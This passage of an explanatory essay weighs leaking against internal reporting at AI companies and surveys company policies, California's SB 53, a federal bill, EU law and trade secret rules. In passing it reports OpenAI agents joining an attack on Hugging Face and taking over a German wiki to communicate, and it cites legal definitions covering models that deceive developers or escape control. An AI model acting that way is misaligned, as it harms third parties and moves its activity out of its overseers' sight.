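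Some leaks also do direct harm. An article about the design of Astra can help competitors, because even knowing that a technique works can save them months of trial and error. The Meta chatbot rules and the OpenAI exit papers gave competitors nothing they could build with. A leak can also do harm by describing how a model helped with a dangerous task or how testers got around its safeguards. A journalist may not recognise which detail is dangerous, and the source cannot withdraw it after publication.

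People other than reporters also want a company's secrets. In October 2026 authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, and the engineer pleaded not guilty. A security team that finds an unexplained disclosure can't tell at first whether it came from a worried researcher or a spy.

A trade secret can be hard to separate from a safety concern. In the Astra article, the design feature that might interest a competitor was also the one that could make the model harder to supervise. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI, among other things, how it had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" on oversight of its agents. OpenAI had by then acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor, so the senator might have asked without the leak. A source could also have raised the safety problem with far less technical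 detail.

Managers who expect leaks tell fewer people. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, has explained why with simple arithmetic. Suppose that 30 people know a secret and each keeps it with probability 95%. If they act independently, the probability that all of them keep it is 0.95^30, or 21%. Telling only five people raises the figure to 77%. Making each of the 30 people 99% reliable would give roughly the same protection, at 74%, but it is much easier to tell fewer people than to make people more reliable.

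The assumption of independence is too strong. Staff who leak about a safety lapse often share a grievance, and when the same concern motivates several people, the chance that nobody talks is higher than the calculation suggests. Managers also don't know how likely anyone is to keep a secret. They still have an incentive to cut the list, and safety staff are easy to cut because a product can ship without them.

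The greatest harm from leaking may be to the cause the leaker wants to help. Safety researchers can change a launch only if they hear about it early and the people running it will discuss its weaknesses in front of them. After a leak, managers may exclude them from those discussions. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three dismissed researchers worried that outsiders could be affected too, because the company might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give evaluators less access. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluation.

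The same concern keeps some staff from speaking publicly even when they would reveal nothing confidential. A researcher who criticises a launch in the press may win that argument but be left out of later ones. They may also doubt that they can explain a technical worry to a general audience without readers taking it as an official statement or as proof of a scandal. These reasons are respectable but also convenient, because they let the researcher keep a well-paid job and go on believing that their influence will matter more next year.

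Staff can discuss a lot with outside researchers without leaking, including published work, general methods and the kinds of failure that worry them, while leaving out the details of unreleased models. Balesni's work involved several companies' commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter describes how he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. This only works if the company and its staff agree on what counts as sensitive. Aschenbrenner says he also checked his document for sensitive details before sharing it, but he still lost his job.

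### Secrecy also costs trust

A company can lose the trust of the public, lawmakers and its own staff by hiding lapses, though defenders of confidentiality tend to describe leakers as the ones who damage trust. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, made this argument against OpenAI after the dismissals. It is an opinion piece, and Karl Koch, who wrote it with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, founded AIWI and so has campaigned on the subject for some time, but the main examples do not depend on his judgment.

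OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Its agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it to communicate. The researchers who uncovered this suggested that OpenAI had known by June, but the public found out in September. Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Representative Casar complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had provided the information that dozens of members of Congress had requested in August (Office of Representative Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

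In their October letter to Altman, the lawmakers cited The New York Times and wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. When OpenAI wrote to Casar on 31 August about its incidents, it left out these warnings, and Congress learned of them from the newspaper.

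So the employees used the internal channel, management turned them down, the danger they described came about, and the company did not mention it when lawmakers asked. An insider who knows that history has less reason to expect that raising a concern internally and waiting will work. That doesn't justify taking every lapse to the press, but a company that wants fewer leaks would do better to disclose incidents before other people find them than to search phones.

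### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George worked on a version of this problem with engineers in mind, including those at Ford who knew about the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He thought that employees owe their company loyalty, but that a threat to the public can outweigh it. He held that they may blow the whistle when three conditions hold:

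1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to their immediate superior and made the moral concern clear.
3. If the superior does nothing effective, the employee has exhausted the internal procedures, usually up to the board.

Two further conditions turn permission into a duty:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
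5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk.

The April 2025 disclosure of OpenAI's shortened safety tests is a useful test case for the scheme. It is unclear whether it meets the first condition. A model that helps someone make a weapon could do terrible harm, but the sources knew that testers had days instead of months, which is a reason to worry about harm and falls well short of showing that it will happen. De George wrote about a finished car with a known defect, while the complaint here was that nobody had tested long enough to know whether there was a defect. Read strictly, his condition would forbid disclosure in exactly the cases where a company has avoided finding out. It seems better to ask whether the lapse creates a serious risk, and the sources probably meet that standard.

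The published accounts don't show whether the second and third conditions were met. Some of the eight may have complained to a manager or gone higher, and others may have gone straight to the newspaper. Outside testers had no superior at OpenAI to complain to. An anonymous source who described their failed attempts to raise the matter internally would reveal their identity to the company. Readers can therefore check whether a named source tried, but for an anonymous one they mostly have to trust that the reporter asked.

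Eight people who agree are a good deal of evidence, but De George wanted documents, and the Financial Times account rested on testimony. The case for the fifth condition looks weaker still, because OpenAI defended its testing and made no promise to allow more time. The sources couldn't have known that in advance, but they had little reason to expect a different response. Under De George's scheme, they therefore had no duty to speak, and whether they had permission depends on what they tried first.

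De George's order of steps works badly for anyone who hopes to stay anonymous. An employee who complains to a manager and then to the board has told the company who holds the concern. If a story about it appears a month later, they will be the first suspect. An anonymous source who skips the internal steps to protect themselves may be acting sensibly, but they give up the best evidence that they had no other choice.

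### Resigning and speaking by name

Some insiders avoid the problem by leaving. The week Beiermeister's dismissal became public, a researcher resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT and said in The New York Times that she feared "a potential for manipulating users". The plans were already public, so she could make her argument without relying on company secrets.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). NPR reported that the Hugging Face attack had contributed to his decision and that lawmakers and others outside the field took notice. Within weeks, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company and called its culture "broken", according to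 Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Readers could judge both men by their names, jobs and possible motives, which they cannot do with "a person familiar with the matter". Neither resignation gave a company reason to search a colleague's phone for the source. Coxon's resignation also drew more attention than most anonymous stories do, perhaps because people more readily believe someone who gives up a job.

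But resigning removes a critic who could see the company's work, and the replacement may object less, as Lovely feared at McKinsey. The person who leaves also remains bound by confidentiality, as Kokotajlo was. Robinson had overseen the reports in which OpenAI describes its safety testing. He could have helped the public most by saying whether any of them left out something important, but he was probably least free to discuss that.

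## Company reporting channels and whistleblower laws

A confidentiality agreement limits what someone like Robinson can tell the public, but it does not bar every report to the authorities. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the whistleblowing policy it republished in January that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures". How much that exception helps depends on the company's procedures and which disclosures the law protects.

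### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026), the company handles misconduct and "AI safety concerns" differently. Staff can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, Legal, Compliance or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports and lets the company reply without learning who sent them. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people.

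OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, but staff can also take concerns to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance then checks with experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

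That is a weak remedy for a tester who thinks a week of testing was too short. Compliance could find that the right executives knew the facts when they chose a week, and close the matter without changing the schedule. OpenAI's two-day and 30-day targets also apply only to misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to tell the person who raised it when the review has ended. But it classes intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct, so a tester who knows that managers deliberately skipped a required test has good reason to report it as misconduct.

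OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating them. Its policy does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, so whether a critic's bad review is retaliation can be disputed. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also points out that OpenAI has not made these promises clearly enforceable in court beyond what the law already requires.

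OpenAI staff may report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. Reporters are not on that list, and OpenAI gives "media leaks" and the use of unapproved communication channels as examples of misconduct. The second example may matter to anyone who discusses work on Signal, as the researchers dismissed in October did. Staff can report suspected leaks through the same hotline that takes safety complaints.

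Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's October 2024 policy because it sent reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The revised policy partly fixed this by having Compliance run the hotline and track each report, and it gives Legal no stated role in reviewing safety concerns. But Legal is still among the teams that handle possible violations of law or policy, and AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of Legal or senior executives.

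Anthropic has published a narrower policy covering suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety commitments. Unpublished policies covered other concerns. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was company co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. This avoids the legal department but creates another conflict of interest, because the officer responsible for the safety policy receives complaints that Anthropic has broken it.

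Anthropic says it considers these internal reports legally protected from retaliation, though AIWI had not yet established the legal basis for this. The policy also seems to let research partners and outside evaluators use the channel. For other safety matters, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mention a forum for suggesting improvements and an emergency system for incidents of harmful use.

Neither company had committed to publishing regular figures on how many people use its channel and what happens to them. Anthropic did share some figures informally in a review with METR and has promised to monitor compliance with its policy. Without published figures, an insider has to judge a channel by its written rules and colleagues' experiences.

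Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, xAI said it kept its policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a poor reason, since outsiders could still judge the policy's quality. Google's entry in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) links to the company's general code of conduct. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy. One company, which AIWI declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication.

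Reporting internally carries some risk even when the channel is good. AIWI cites figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblower cases at the SEC in 2021 began with an internal report, as did 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. If both figures described the same people, those who reported internally would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who went straight to the SEC, but the groups differ, so this is only a rough guide. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a company cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

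### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected some AI company staff in California who report dangers, even ones that may not be illegal. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A safety tester probably qualifies, a marketing employee almost certainly does not, and a contractor does not.

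A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

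The employee may also report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, and the law sets no threshold of deaths or damage for these reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If a company skips a test it promised in that framework, a covered employee can report the breach without predicting any casualties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) omits this when it describes SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

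For either kind of report, the employee needs "reasonable cause" to believe that the information shows the danger or the breach. She can be wrong, but she needs facts that would persuade a reasonable person in her position. She may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. A reporter is clearly not a federal authority, and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, doubts whether a member of Congress is one.

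Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for employees who believe "in good faith" that there is such a danger or breach. This is a lower standard because it requires only an honest belief, however strong the evidence is. The company must update the employee who made the report every month and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused. AIWI found neither commitment in OpenAI's policy.

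The lower standard lets someone with an honest but thinly supported worry use the channel. As written, though, the ban on retaliation applies to employees with reasonable cause, so if the company works out who that person is, they may have no claim under SB 53.

An employee who sues has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and it can award legal fees. Luskin objects that the law does not specify back pay or other damages.

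### The fight over who SB 53 covers

Earlier drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors, corporate officers and board members. In early September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed the bill, amendments removed them and narrowed the range of dangers staff could report. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had wanted the changes, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, could not recall the details, and his office would not name anyone. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, two groups that had supported an early draft, criticised the result.

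The law lets covered employees report danger and risk, so a tester need not wait for an injury. The newspaper therefore overstates the law's limits when it reports that staff generally have no protection until harm has occurred. Three of the four types of critical safety incident do involve actual harm, but that definition determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against whistleblower provisions on those grounds, though Anthropic eventually supported SB 53.

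The law lets employees report only to officials or people inside the company, and the state exempts those reports from public records requests. Covering contractors would therefore have let few secrets reach competitors, though it would have given officials more reports to read, some of them unfounded. California's expert panel had recommended covering contractors, who often do the testing.

California's general whistleblower statute still protects employees outside the safety roles if they report a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report breaches of its transparency rules. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework may have broken no law. A large developer that does so now violates SB 53, so the general statute now covers reports of this too.

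### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover many more people. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, current and former employees and contractors could report three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal leading AI technology
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

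Under the bill, insiders could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or someone in the company with power to act. They would need only a reasonable belief, and the bill has no threshold of 50 victims. Like SB 53, it does not protect disclosures to reporters.

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal fees. Companies could not use a contract to make staff waive these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

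Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, set out amendments for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, another nonprofit. Their most persuasive proposal is to remove the words about failing to respond "appropriately". Under the current wording, a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence.

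Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting researchers at outside evaluation organisations, whom the bill may miss because they are not employees or contractors of the AI company they test for. They would explicitly include equity among the remedies, since courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. They would also protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This protection resembles the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, but it would be legally binding.

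Congress has been slow to act. The bill's sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and it is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the same month, also has a section on retaliation.

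*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the defence bill had passed the full House but had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee in the Senate. In December 2026 an insider should treat the federal protections as a proposal and check whether the final bill includes them before relying on them.

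### When European law protects going public

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects some people who go to the press. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, provided they reasonably believe that they are reporting a breach of EU law in one of the fields it lists. Under Article 15, they may disclose the matter publicly in any of these situations:

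- They have reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and it has taken no appropriate action in time, which usually means three months and at most six.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that going to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

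OpenAI summarises these rules for its European staff in an appendix to its policy, but the summary suggests that an unanswered internal report alone may meet the first condition. Article 15 of the directive also requires a report to an authority, so an employee who relied on the summary could go to a newspaper too early.

The directive also protects people who disclosed information anonymously and were later identified, if they met its conditions. This is the closest any of these laws comes to protecting a leaker.

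The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Under the Act's original timetable, that provision took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, AI staff had to fit their concern into another field the directive covers, such as product safety or data protection. The EU opened a secure tool for reporting breaches of the Act in November 2025, so for some months people could report a breach without being sure of protection.

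### Trade secrets

A whistleblower who is protected from dismissal can still be sued for revealing trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes a narrow exception. It gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

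The immunity does not cover disclosures to reporters, and it does not prevent the employer from firing the person who made the disclosure. It also does not excuse breaking into files or cover reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 has widened this older protection too, because a suspected breach of its transparency rules is a suspected violation of law.

### A tester with a shortened schedule

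Suppose a tester works in San Francisco for a large frontier AI company, checking whether new models could help with cyberattacks. She learns that managers have cut safety testing from months to days, as sources told the Financial Times about OpenAI in April 2025. The table shows how each law applies to her. The European row assumes she works in Dublin instead.

| Law | Is she covered? | Does the subject qualify? | May she tell a regulator? | May she tell a reporter? |
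|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably, as an employee who assesses these risks | Yes, if the cut breaks the published framework; otherwise she needs evidence of a catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| California's general statute | Yes | Only if she reasonably believes the cut breaks a law, such as SB 53 | Yes | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes, even as a contractor | Perhaps, if she can point to a specific danger and a poor response to it | Yes, or Congress | No |
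| EU directive | Yes, even as a contractor | Yes, if she reasonably believes the cut breaches the AI Act | Yes | Only under the conditions in Article 15 |
| US trade secret immunity | Yes | Only for a suspected violation of law | Yes, in confidence | No |

In California, her case depends mostly on how the company worded its framework. If it promised a particular test that can't be done in a few days, she has a strong case for reporting a breach. If it promised only "appropriate" testing, the company can reply that faster, automated tests are appropriate. She would then have to show a risk of mass casualties, which is very hard without the longer tests. Large developers may also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

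She would have a similar problem in Dublin. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models and to assess and reduce systemic risks, but a short test does not automatically breach it. An authority can also take three months to respond, and the launch may be days away. To go to a reporter before the launch, she would probably have to rely on imminent danger or on good reasons to distrust the authority.

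SB 53 would not protect a contractor doing the same work in California. An employee in New York might be better protected than one in San Francisco, because New York's general whistleblower law covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" without requiring the danger to be catastrophic. None of the American laws in the table would protect an insider who briefed a reporter, even if she had tried every other route first.

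### Getting advice first

AIWI recommends that insiders see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even within the company. The company's own lawyers are unsuitable because they have to act in the company's interest. An independent lawyer can work out whether the tester is a covered employee, compare the company's conduct with its published framework, and contact an authority without giving her name. The trade secret immunity allows her to show the lawyer confidential technical material if she suspects a violation of law. AIWI can put insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free and offers grants towards whistleblowers' legal defence.

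Some insiders are unsure whether they have found a danger, which is a question for a technical expert more than a lawyer. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them consult independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The tester could ask how long it usually takes to find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, without naming the model or her employer. She would have to apply the general answer to her own case. But if several experts thought a few days could be enough, she might decide against a risky complaint, and if they were alarmed, she would have better grounds for a formal one.

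She should get this advice before she files an internal report, because the order of steps can affect her rights. For example, if she believes the company has misled investors about its testing and reports this only internally, the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law, would not protect her from retaliation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC.
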